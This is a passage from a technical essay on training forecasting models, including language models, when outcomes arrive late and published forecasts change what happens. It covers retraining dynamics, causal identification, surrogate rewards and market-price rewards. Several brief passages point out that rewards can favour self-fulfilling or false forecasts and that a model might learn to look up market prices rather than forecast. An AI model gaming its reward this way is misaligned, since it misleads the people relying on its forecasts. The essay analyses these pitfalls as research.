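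GRPO therefore computes a separate ratio for each token, the current model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's, and limits the ratio's effect. With a limit of 20%, a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once the current model is over 20% more likely to write it than the old model was, and a token from a failed attempt stops contributing once the current model is over 20% less likely to write it. The forecast of 40%, treated as a single token, has a ratio of 0.1. If it scored badly, it has no effect on the update, because the current model is already far less likely to make it. If it scored well, the update makes it more likely, but at a tenth of the usual strength.

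*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using attempts that were ten updates out of date. A few heavily weighted attempts dominated the updates, and then both reward and accuracy dropped abruptly. The usual measure of this dominance is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If nine attempts have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only about 1.2. Capping each attempt's weight at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other limits tested, but didn't prevent it.

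Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the age of attempts restricts the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two small Llama models on attempts from a copy of the model that they refreshed at fixed intervals. Doubling the interval roughly halved the largest learning rate that avoided a collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a long period of improving rewards is weak evidence that training is stable.

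In live forecasting, every outcome belongs to an old attempt, whereas researchers working on mathematics problems can generate fresh attempts at any time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes new versions that arrive while a model is writing an attempt from those that arrive while the finished attempt waits to be used. For a forecast with a one-year delay, nearly all the lag comes from waiting. The paper also describes a rule that admits only attempts at most k versions old. With a new version every two months, setting k to 3 would admit only outcomes known within eight months, and in the default example all of those outcomes are defaults. The rule is meant to keep training stable, but here it would produce the same bias as training only on questions that resolve early.

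*FutureWorld* updates its model once a day and waits only a day for outcomes, so each reward updates a model that is one version newer than the one that made the prediction.

### Repeated retraining with a one-year delay

Supervised retraining needs no importance ratios, but old data still slow it down when forecasts influence outcomes. In Hardt's linear model, a newly trained model forecasts the default rate that it finds in its data, and that rate depends on the forecasts of the model before it. If t counts months and there is no delay, the next forecast is

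f(t + 1) = s + βf(t).

With s = 0.2 and β = 0.5, a first forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375. The gap between the forecast and 0.4 halves every month.

Hardt's equation has no resolution delay, but adding one takes a single change. If outcomes take twelve months to arrive, the model released in month t + 1 learns from forecasts published in month t − 12:

f(t + 1) = s + βf(t − 12).

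The institute now publishes 0.2 for the first thirteen months, 0.3 for the next thirteen and 0.35 for the thirteen after that. With the delay, the gap to 0.4 halves every thirteen months instead of every month, so getting within one percentage point takes 65 months instead of five.

The endpoint is the same in both cases, because a forecast that no longer changes must satisfy f = s + βf whatever the delay, which gives f = s/(1 − β). Retraining also reaches it under the same condition, that β lies between −1 and 1. Retraining every month gains nothing in this simple model, because an institute that retrained once every thirteen months would publish exactly the same forecasts.

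Negative feedback makes the forecasts swing. Suppose a high forecast prompts a rescue, with β = −0.5 and s = 0.6, so that the accurate forecast is again 0.4. The institute publishes 0.6 for thirteen months, 0.3 for the next thirteen, and then 0.45. The swings shrink, but each full cycle lasts 26 months, and someone looking at the default rate could mistake the swings for an ordinary business cycle.

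If β is 1 or more, retraining pushes the forecast to its upper limit, with or without a delay. Hardt's remedy penalizes large forecasts by dividing each new forecast by one plus the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is stronger than β − 1, retraining settles, but on a forecast below the true chance. In the default example, a penalty of 0.5 would hold the forecast at 0.2, when the true chance is 0.3. The institute could convert the 0.2 back to 0.4 if it knew β, which Hardt estimates from successive models.

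### Chance and change

Real default rates also vary by chance. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that if each round brings the same limited number of cases, the retrained model keeps moving around the endpoint and never settles. By their formula, an institute that learned from 100 similar firms a month would typically miss the endpoint of 0.4 by about 5.7 percentage points. A delay doesn't make this typical error larger, but it does make individual errors recur later. A month with unusually many defaults raises the forecast, the higher forecast causes extra defaults, and half of the original error returns thirteen months later.

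Kabra and Patel's remedy is to keep each new model closer to the previous one as time goes on. In this example, this means averaging all the outcomes so far, which removes the noise but takes much longer to reach the endpoint. Hardt found the same slowdown in language models trained on data that includes everything earlier models produced. Ignoring noise, an institute that averaged all its past outcomes would need about 130 monthly retrainings, instead of five, to come within a percentage point of 0.4, even if outcomes arrived immediately.

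If the stable signal keeps moving, delay causes a lasting forecast error. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining, but there may be no single endpoint. Suppose firms' underlying risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month. Without delay, the institute's forecasts would trail the true chance of default by 0.2 points. With a one-year delay, they would eventually trail it by 2.6 points, for as long as the rise lasted. If lenders ignored the forecasts, that gap would be 1.3 points, so feedback accounts for half of it.

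### Two ways to take smaller steps

Many systems move the current model part of the way towards new data instead of retraining it fully. Let η be the fraction of the error that each update corrects, and let d count the updates made during the wait. The average outcome arriving today is s + βf(t − d), because lenders reacted to the old forecast. The institute could measure its error against its current forecast:

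f(t + 1) = f(t) + η[s + βf(t − d) − f(t)].

Or it could measure the error against the old forecast, which is the one that lenders saw:

f(t + 1) = f(t) + η[s + βf(t − d) − f(t − d)].

Supervised training measures the error against the current forecast, because the current model answers the old question again. Measuring it against the old forecast may seem fairer, and it is what forecasters do when they find that last year's forecasts were ten points too low and raise this year's to compensate. The two methods give very different results in the default example, with monthly updates, a delay of twelve months, η = 0.5 and a starting forecast of 0.2:

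| Updates since outcomes began to arrive | Forecast, if the error is measured against the current forecast | Forecast, if the error is measured against the old forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.36 | below zero |

An institute that uses the old forecast reaches 0.40 after four months and keeps raising it for nine more, because the outcomes that arrive still belong to forecasts of 0.2 and each shows that 0.2 was too low. The institute corrects the same mistake thirteen times, and its forecast reaches 0.85 before it learns how the first corrected forecast turned out.

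Delay can't destabilize an institute that uses the current forecast, provided that β lies between −1 and 1 and η is above 0 and at most 1. Let e be the gap between the forecast and the endpoint. Subtracting the endpoint from both sides of the equation gives

e(t + 1) = (1 − η)e(t) + ηβe(t − d).

The new gap is a weighted average of two earlier gaps, after multiplying the older one by β. It is therefore never larger than the larger of the two, and the gaps shrink to zero over time, however long the delay. Outside that range of β, a delay can prevent the forecasts from settling. With β = −1.5 and η = 0.5, for example, they settle quickly without a delay but swing more and more widely with a delay of twelve months.

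For an institute that uses the old forecast, the gap follows

e(t + 1) = e(t) − η(1 − β)e(t − d).

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, recounts a theorem about equations of this form. The gap dies away only if η(1 − β) is above zero and below 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)), which is the same as

2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

This limit is 2 without delay, about 0.126 with a delay d of 12 updates, and about 0.031 when d is 50. In the default example 1 − β is 0.5, so η has to stay below about 0.25 when d is 12 and below about 0.06 when d is 50.

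The sine comes from the forecast's behavior at the limit, where it swings in a wave of constant height. The wave repeats every 4d + 2 updates, or 50 months in the example. Each correction arrives a quarter of a wave late, so it pushes the forecast in the wrong direction half the time. From one update to the next, a wave of that length changes by at most 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)) times its height. The correction has to supply exactly that change, and larger corrections make the wave grow.

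In *At Stability's Edge*, Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for neural networks trained on many machines at once, where a machine may calculate a correction from an outdated copy of the model. Their formula has the curvature of the loss in place of 1 − β. To test it, they trained an image classifier without delay until it had settled, then introduced delays of different lengths. The largest learning rate at which the classifier stayed settled fell in inverse proportion to the delay, matching the formula. With momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, the learning rate had to be even smaller.

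Smaller steps mean slower learning. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, for bowl-shaped losses, a delay of d multiplies the number of updates needed by about d. No method in a large family relying on delayed corrections can avoid this. Adibi, Dal Fabbro and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates*, extended the result to methods such as temporal-difference learning, where successive observations resemble one another. If the observations take longer than the delay to become nearly independent, the paper's bound on learning speed depends on that time instead of the delay.

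Adibi and colleagues also propose skipping any correction calculated from a model too different from the current one. The speed of learning then depends on the average delay instead of the longest, because a few very late corrections no longer force every step to be small. For a forecaster, skipping these corrections has the same drawback as an age limit on attempts, since the late outcomes may be mostly survivals. Storing outcomes instead of errors is simpler and lets the institute compare each outcome with its current model's prediction.

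### When readers respond slowly

The equations so far assume that lenders react fully to each forecast as soon as it appears. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let people's present behaviour depend on their past behaviour. In one of their examples, several groups hear about new models at different speeds, so one group reacts to the latest model while another still reacts to an older one. In another, the whole population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its full response each round.

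Suppose lenders close a fifth of the gap between their working forecast and the latest one each month. Their working forecast then follows the same equation as a model that measures its errors against its current forecast, with η = 0.2. With the one-year delay, this gradual adjustment makes the forecasts' distance from their endpoint halve about every 17 months instead of every 13. It doesn't change the endpoint or make the forecasts unstable.

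Memory can do more harm if it adds to people's response as well as delaying it. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each outcome is 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each outcome becomes 1 plus 2ε times the one before. If ε is 0.6, each change in the outcome is 1.2 times the last and retraining never settles, although it would if people had no memory. This happens because a lasting one-unit rise in the prediction eventually raises the outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 units, so the relevant value of β is 1.5 rather than 0.6.

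A developer who knows that people respond slowly might wait for them to catch up before retraining. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation of credit scoring, using data on 18,357 people and three groups that reacted at different speeds. Waiting required fewer retrainings when people's responses were weak or moderate, but retraining every round took less total time in every setting they tried. With either approach, when responses were moderate, the group that heard first about each new model received about 2% more predictions that its members would repay than the slowest group did over the first ten rounds.

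### Estimating the lag

A forecaster who knew how long people take to respond could build that lag into the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate the lag from past data in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*. For COVID-19, they shift a record of people's movements in time and choose the shift that makes it most similar to a record of deaths. One neural network then predicts people's movements, and another uses that prediction to forecast deaths for the next eight weeks. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced average errors by 37.1% for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and by 12.8% for forecasts of road traffic over the next two hours.

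The method assumes that the lag found in the training data will stay the same. It also covers only shifts up to the length of the forecast, so a model that forecasts eight weeks ahead couldn't detect a response that takes a year. The calculation doesn't use published forecasts. Zhao and colleagues estimate the lag between movement and deaths, which would exist even if nobody read a forecast.

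## Can a prediction's effect be told apart from everything else that happened?

The effect on a firm of publishing a forecast of 0.4 rather than 0.2 is the difference between what happens if the institute publishes 0.4 and what would have happened if it had published 0.2. Only one of these two outcomes ever occurs.

Average effects are easier to learn, but they can hide opposite effects on different firms. In the default example, raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.4 adds ten defaults per 100 firms. The default rates would be the same whether the higher forecast made ten firms default and saved none, or made 15 default and prompted rescues that saved five others.

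*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines two average effects of a prediction system. The deployment effect is the change in average outcomes from using the system rather than not using it. The retraining effect is the change in average outcomes from replacing the old version of the model with a new one. If the institute replaced a model that forecasts 0.4 with one that forecasts 0.3, the retraining effect would be a five-point drop in defaults.

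Their main example shows what can happen when nobody measures these effects. A model flags people whose risk of a bad outcome is above one half, and someone steps in and prevents the outcome in every flagged case. In the resulting data, the flagged people look the same as people who were never in danger. A model retrained on that data stops flagging them, and the bad outcomes return.

### Why forecasts match outcomes they don't influence

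Forecasts and outcomes usually agree because both depend on the same facts. Heavy debts raise both a firm's forecast risk of default and its actual risk, whether or not any lender reads the forecast. Shared causes like this also made it hard to measure the effect of auditors' warnings.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if a model always turns the same facts into the same prediction, the prediction's effect can't be determined from its records without further assumptions. Suppose the institute's model works this way and default rates match its forecasts exactly. As with the firms that had a hidden weakness, two explanations fit the same records. β could be zero, or 0.5, with lenders' reactions causing half of each firm's risk. The explanations differ only in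 what would happen under forecasts the institute hasn't published. If it lowered every forecast by 0.1, defaults would stay the same under the first and fall by five percentage points under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated this problem using census data on people's incomes. They let predictions shift the outcomes by a known amount, then trained a second model on the facts, the predictions and the outcomes, an approach they call predicting from predictions. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the facts, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the predictions, including the part that came from the facts. When the prediction model was then changed, the second model made larger errors than a model that ignored the predictions.

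### What a longer wait lets in

The longer an outcome takes, the more confounding events can affect it. Suppose the institute publishes 0.2 for every firm one year and 0.4 the next, then compares the default rates. Interest rates, energy prices and tax rules will also have changed. If each month's events push the default rate up or down at random by about one point, a comparison of two one-month periods will typically be off by 1.4 points, and a comparison of two one-year periods by 4.9 points. A ten-point effect might still stand out, but a two-point one wouldn't. Studying more firms won't reduce this error, because the events affect all of them. If the events push in the same direction month after month, as in a recession, the error grows faster.

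Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside events to the theory of retraining. In their model, the data in each round are a mixture:

data = (1 − a) × part that responds to the model + a × part that changes for other reasons.

The outside share, a, lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from round to round. Suppose half of the firms borrow from lenders who ignore the institute, and 40% of those firms default. The other half behave as in the default example. A single forecast of 0.40 for all the firms then matches the overall default rate. If the default rate in the outside half rises to 50%, the matching forecast rises to about 0.47.

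Their main theorem compares repeated retraining with using the matching model in every round. The total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant times the sum of two distances: how far the first model was from the matching one, and how far the matching one has moved since. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly. If they stop changing, the total extra loss stops growing.

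The theorem requires the response to the model to be weak enough, but the response can be stronger when a large share of the data comes from outside. In the default example, β must be below 1 if all lenders react to the forecasts, and below 2 if at least half of the data always comes from outside.

Lee and Zrnic also ran a simulation of credit scoring in which some applicants changed their details to improve their scores and others didn't. When the second group's characteristics changed at random, retraining did worse the larger that group was, but when they stayed fixed, it did better.

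Retraining can adapt a model to a rising default rate even if no one knows why the rate rose. Finding the model that scores best is harder, because a model's score depends on how people respond to it. One of Lee and Zrnic's methods deploys two slightly different models at the same time, each to half of the population, and compares their scores. Outside events affect both halves, so their effects largely cancel in the comparison.

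Like reinforcement learning, this method can give a forecast credit for influencing the outcome. If the institute published 0.39 for half of the firms and 0.41 for the other half, the average Brier scores would be 0.239 and 0.241, so the method would lower the forecast. But the institute would need about 19,000 firms in each half for a gap this small to be twice its standard error.

### Estimating β from two retraining steps

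Hardt shows that if nothing else changes, ordinary retraining already reveals the feedback strength. Under the retraining equation from the previous section, without delay, each change in the forecast is β times the change before it. So

β = (third forecast − second forecast) / (second forecast − first forecast).

Forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 rise by 0.10 and then by 0.05, which gives a ratio of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The stable signal is then 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the institute can go straight to the matching forecast of 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 without further retraining.

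If the economy weakens and s rises from 0.20 to 0.25 before the second step, the third forecast is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the estimate of β doubles to 0.10/0.10 = 1.0. With a β of 1, no forecast could match the default rate it led to, so the institute would conclude that retraining could never settle, when it would actually settle at 0.5. If s had fallen to 0.15 instead, the third forecast would have been 0.30 and the estimate of β zero, wrongly implying that the forecasts had no effect on lenders.

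Hardt points out that the calculation no longer isolates β when s or β drifts. If only s changes, the error in the estimate is the change in s divided by the first change in the forecast. The same small drift therefore causes a larger error as retraining converges and the forecast changes less each time. A rise of 0.01 in s turns an estimate of 0.5 into 0.6 if the first two forecasts are 0.2 and 0.3, but into 1.3 if they are 0.375 and 0.3875.

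Delay makes drift more likely. If outcomes take twelve months, the forecast changes only once every thirteen months, so s would have to stay constant for about two years. Sampling error also matters. Hardt's result assumes that the institute knows the default rates exactly, but if the institute estimated each rate from 100 firms, the standard error of β would be roughly 0.7, larger than β itself. With 10,000 firms, the standard error would be about 0.07.

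The institute could correct for the drift by keeping the forecast at 0.2 for a randomly chosen group of firms. When s rose, that group's default rate would rise from 30% to 35%. The other firms' rate would rise from 30% to 40%, because their forecast would also rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Subtracting the shared five-point rise leaves five points due to the 0.1 rise in the forecast, which gives the correct β of 0.5.

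### Variation that the facts don't explain

The comparison group works because similar firms receive different forecasts. The simplest way to create such differences is to add a small random number to each forecast. Some organisations already add noise to published figures to protect people's privacy. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues with 200,000 records, even a little noise allowed the second model to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the facts.

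The noise has to cover the forecasts the institute wants to know about. Randomly changing forecasts by two points would teach it little about the effect of a jump from 0.2 to 0.6. Randomness may also be unacceptable when predictions affect people's lives. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle for lenders who might want to assign interest rates at random to see who repays.

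Without randomness, researchers can sometimes identify the effect of forecasts because it differs in shape from the effect of the facts. Suppose that a firm's risk rises in a straight line with its debt, but the institute's forecasts curve upwards. If default rates curve too, the curve must come from the forecasts, and if it is half as strong as the curve in the forecasts, β is 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this works whenever the prediction model is more complex than the true effect of the facts. However, researchers can't confirm this condition from the same records. If debt itself has a curved effect on risk, they will wrongly attribute that curve to the forecasts.

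Another way to isolate a prediction's effect is to compare cases on either side of a cut-off. Many systems turn a continuous score into labels such as "low risk" and "high risk". Cases just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical, but people see different labels and may treat them differently. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off then measures the label's effect, at least for cases near it.

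All of these methods need a record of every prediction that people saw, which few public datasets include. The record matters more when outcomes are slow, because developers may have replaced the model several times before anyone can study its effects. Recording what people did in response also helps. If forecasts affect defaults only through interest rates, for example, records of rates and defaults from before and after publication can help researchers estimate what would have happened without the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that without experiments, researchers can't estimate the effects of forecasts unless they have such additional measurements or make further assumptions.

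Comparing individual cases can still miss effects that spread from one case to others, as when gloomy forecasts make lenders more cautious overall. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, and leave the more general problem for later work.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether predictions are changing a stream of data at all. The test divides cases into groups and gives each group a fixed prediction, regardless of what the real model would have predicted. It swaps the predictions after a set number of cases and repeats this many times. If predictions have an effect, a given kind of case should become more or less common depending on which prediction it has been receiving.

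In their simulations, the test detected weak effects more often when the stretches between swaps were longer, because the feedback had more time to build up. When predictions had no effect, the test still gave a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the setting, although the researchers had set the detection threshold at 1%. Changes from other causes could also hide a real effect. For the institute, each stretch would have to last longer than lenders take to respond, so several swaps could take years.

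### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. For a score issued at the start of eighth grade, when most students are 13, the outcome isn't known for almost five years. The model used in 2020–21 therefore had to be trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

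Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system using four year groups, about 215,000 students. About 97% of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. These differences do not show that the warnings did harm, because the system was designed to pick out students who were already struggling, and a successful warning would raise their chance of graduating.

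The scores were also too pessimistic. For example, white students given about a 35% chance of graduating did so about 80% of the time. Most of that 45-point gap was probably ordinary forecasting error rather than an effect of the warnings, because it is far larger than any effect the researchers considered plausible.

To measure the effect itself, the researchers used the system's cut-off, a graduation probability of 0.785. The system put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each score. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range was below the cut-off, low risk if it was all above, and moderate risk if the cut-off fell inside it. A student with a score just under 0.755 therefore usually got a high-risk label, while a student just over 0.755 got a moderate one. The researchers compared students within one percentage point of each boundary, in districts where staff logged in to the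 system at least once a year:

| Change in label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates suggest that the warnings helped, but both intervals include zero. The researchers also checked whether the scores improved predictions of graduation when a model already had all the other information about a student. This test, a use of predicting from predictions, also couldn't rule out that the system had no effect.

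The long wait limited the amount of data but didn't bias the comparison. The COVID-19 pandemic began while the last two year groups were still in high school, but it affected students on both sides of the boundary. By 2021, nearly eight years after the first scores, only four year groups had both eighth-grade scores and graduation results. With twice as many students, the confidence interval around an estimate of 4.8 points would have just excluded zero, but getting that many would have meant waiting for about four more year groups to graduate.

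A randomized trial avoids the need for a cut-off, but researchers still have to wait for students to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial by the US Department of Education in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools adopted an early warning system. After one year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. The trial was too short to measure the full effect on graduation.

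The Wisconsin estimates cover only the effect of a change of label for students near a boundary, so they don't show what the whole system achieved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so the estimates also can't show which kinds of help worked.

### Advertisements that got credit for other people's plans

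Companies can run experiments much more easily in advertising, and the results show how wrong the usual way of assigning credit can be. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay that measured how much its search engine adverts increased sales. The real returns were only a fraction of what estimates made without experiments suggested. Those estimates rely on the link between clicks and purchases, but people who already intend to buy something are also more likely to click on an advert for it.

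In the clearest case, adverts shown to people who searched for a brand name such as "eBay" had no measurable short-term benefit. Suppose 1,000 people search for the company by name, and 100 of them click on its advert and buy something. The company would credit the advert with 100 purchases. If it hid the advert from another 1,000 such people and 100 of them still bought something through the ordinary search result, the advert's measured effect would be zero.

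For other search terms, the adverts increased purchases by new and infrequent customers. But most of the advertising spending went on frequent customers, whose purchases the adverts didn't affect, and the average return was negative.

The corrections for late purchases described earlier don't solve this problem, because they estimate how many people will buy after clicking, not how many will buy because of the advert. Some of the 31% increase in purchases in the live test of the weighted model may have come from people who would have bought without seeing an advert. A system that gets credit for every purchase after a click will learn to find likely buyers, whether or not adverts can persuade them. Counting purchases for 30 days instead of one captures more slow buyers, but also credits the advert with more purchases that had other causes.

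## Can a predictor be rewarded before the outcome is known?

Waiting a year for each outcome slows training, but waiting ten years makes it almost impossible, because developers would replace the model many times before the first outcome arrived. Past questions don't help much with forecasts that far ahead, because a language model has usually read about the last ten years. Only a model whose training text ended ten years ago could practise on ten-year questions that have since resolved.

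Developers who want long-range forecasts need a surrogate, something they can measure early and use in place of the outcome. It might be an early sign of the result, a prediction-market price, the forecaster's own later estimate, other people's forecasts or a grade for the forecaster's reasoning.

### When an early measurement is enough

Economists have the same problem when they evaluate policies, since it can take decades to see how a programme for young children affects their earnings as adults. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. Researchers first use older records to learn how the early measurements predict the outcome. They then run an experiment, take the same measurements and predict each participant's outcome. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated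 groups is the estimated long-term effect. In a Californian job training experiment, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

Suppose the institute publishes a default forecast of 0.2 for a random half of a set of similar firms and 0.4 for the rest, then notes which firms pay a supplier late within three months. In older records, 70% of firms that paid late went on to default within the year, compared with 20% of the others. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second pay late, the predicted default rates are

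0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The estimated effect of the higher forecast is ten percentage points, which is correct, and the institute has it nine months early.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. First, nothing hidden may affect both who gets the treatment and how they do, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment. Third, the early measurements must carry the treatment's whole effect, so that once they are known, knowing who got the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. If the higher forecast made only 30% of firms pay late, and had the rest of its effect when loans came up for renewal in the autumn, the predicted default rate would be 35% and the surrogate would miss half the effect.

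Even when a change's whole effect on the outcome passes through a measurement, that measurement can mislead if some hidden factor influences both it and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that greatly increases use of a service among people who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces use among people who were close to cancelling. Average use rises while the number of subscribers falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

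A valid surrogate also rewards a model sooner for influencing the outcome. Suppose the institute rewards each forecast for being close to the firm's predicted default rate, which is 0.7 if the firm has paid late and 0.2 if it hasn't. If the share of late payers keeps rising in step with the forecast, the average squared error is 0.06 for the accurate forecast of 0.4 and 0.04 for a false forecast of zero. The false forecast scores better, as it does under the Brier score, but the reward now arrives after three months instead of a year. The surrogate is valid when the forecast affects defaults only through late payments, so a reward based on late payments includes that whole effect.

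### How well surrogates predict

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked surrogates against later results at Netflix. An A/B test randomly gives users different versions of a product. For 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization software, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict a measure of members' behaviour averaged over 63 days. They then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data.

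The surrogate, based on 14 days of data, agreed with the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time, but agreement was easy because most versions had no clear effect. Of the versions that looked worth launching after 14 days, 79% still did after 63 days. The surrogate found only 65% of the versions that the full data favoured, though it never recommended one that the full data showed to be harmful. The researchers still prefer short tests, because Netflix could run up to four times as many and would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the missed improvements.

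Forecasting is a harder case. Netflix was predicting an average from the first two weeks of the same measure, but a default or an election happens only once, so there is no early data on the outcome itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, and lists rare one-time events among the cases where such simple surrogates can do badly. The experts thought it uncommon for short-term and long-term effects to point in opposite directions, but this happened when Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for a random group of users, who were more active after a month and less active after two years.

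Using a surrogate as a target can also make it a worse predictor of the outcome. One of the experts described a company that finds that people who use its service seven days after joining tend to still use it after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will open the app that day, but day-seven use will no longer predict day-60 use well. Training a forecaster on a surrogate carries the same risk, since the model will learn whatever raises the reward. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires some long experiments. For a forecaster, this means waiting for some real outcomes, though checking a surrogate takes far fewer than training a model does.

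### Impatient bandits

A learner can use both early measurements and the final result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Spotify to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for two months. A standard bandit learner that waits 60 days for each result would learn nothing about a new show in its first 60 days, however many people tried it. Yet each listener's behaviour reveals a little more of the final result every day.

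The system uses complete listening histories for older shows to learn how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, it combines all the partial histories to estimate average long-term listening and measures how uncertain that estimate is. Before each recommendation, it draws a plausible value for every show from these estimates and picks the show with the highest value. A show with a poor first week can therefore still be recommended again if there is little data about it.

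The guarantee on the system's regret improves as early listening provides more information about the final result. For example, if first-week listening had a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total, a linear prediction based on it would explain 64% of the variance in that total. If early listening provided no information, the guarantee would be the usual one for delayed feedback. Spotify tested the method on real users, found large benefits and now uses it in its main recommendation system.

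A similar learner could use late payments, loan renewals and missed instalments to update its estimate of a firm's default risk throughout the year. It would need to learn from complete histories of earlier firms, and such histories rarely exist for questions that take ten years to resolve.

### Rewards from market prices

On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 30%. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small language models to match the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions.

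Prices may also be less noisy than outcomes. A forecast of one in six that a die will land on a given number is exactly right, but the outcome will always be 0 or 1. Levy tested how much this matters with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for how close it came to the right answer. For another, a random draw replaced each right answer with 0 or 100, so that a right answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got about 67.5%, so the second model had learned nothing useful from the noisy rewards.

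This probably overstates the advantage of prices. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the outcome-based experiments divided rewards by their standard deviation, which weakens their results. That division can push forecasts towards 0 or 1, and Turtel and colleagues trained good forecasters on real outcomes without it.

The models learned to match prices. Levy measured this with cross-entropy, the average log loss a forecast would get if the price were the event's true chance. Training reduced it from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.62. The trained models therefore agreed more closely with traders, but this doesn't show that they were better at predicting events.

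A model trained only on prices will also find it hard to beat the market, so *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using prices alongside outcomes. It describes an earlier scheme that counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct if the price was 60% and the event happened. Models might also learn to look up the price instead of forecasting. *FutureWorld* doesn't block prediction markets from its search results, so rewarding a model for matching prices there could mainly teach it to find them.

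Prices are least reliable for distant events. If a market pays no interest, a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere has no reason to pay more than 68 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years. The share price of a near-certain event can therefore stay well below the event's true probability.

### Agreeing with later forecasts or with other people

The institute could instead score its March forecast against its own September forecast, which draws on six more months of evidence. Temporal-difference learning uses the same idea. If the later forecast is right on average, the expected squared error of an early forecast f is

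(f − p)² + V,

where p is the chance of the event given what the institute knew in March, and V is the variance of the September forecast. The best choice is still f = p, and V is smaller than the p(1 − p) that comes from scoring against the outcome, unless the institute is already certain of the answer by September. But any bias in the later forecasts passes to the earlier ones. A model could also score perfectly by answering 50% in both months, so training needs some real outcomes too.

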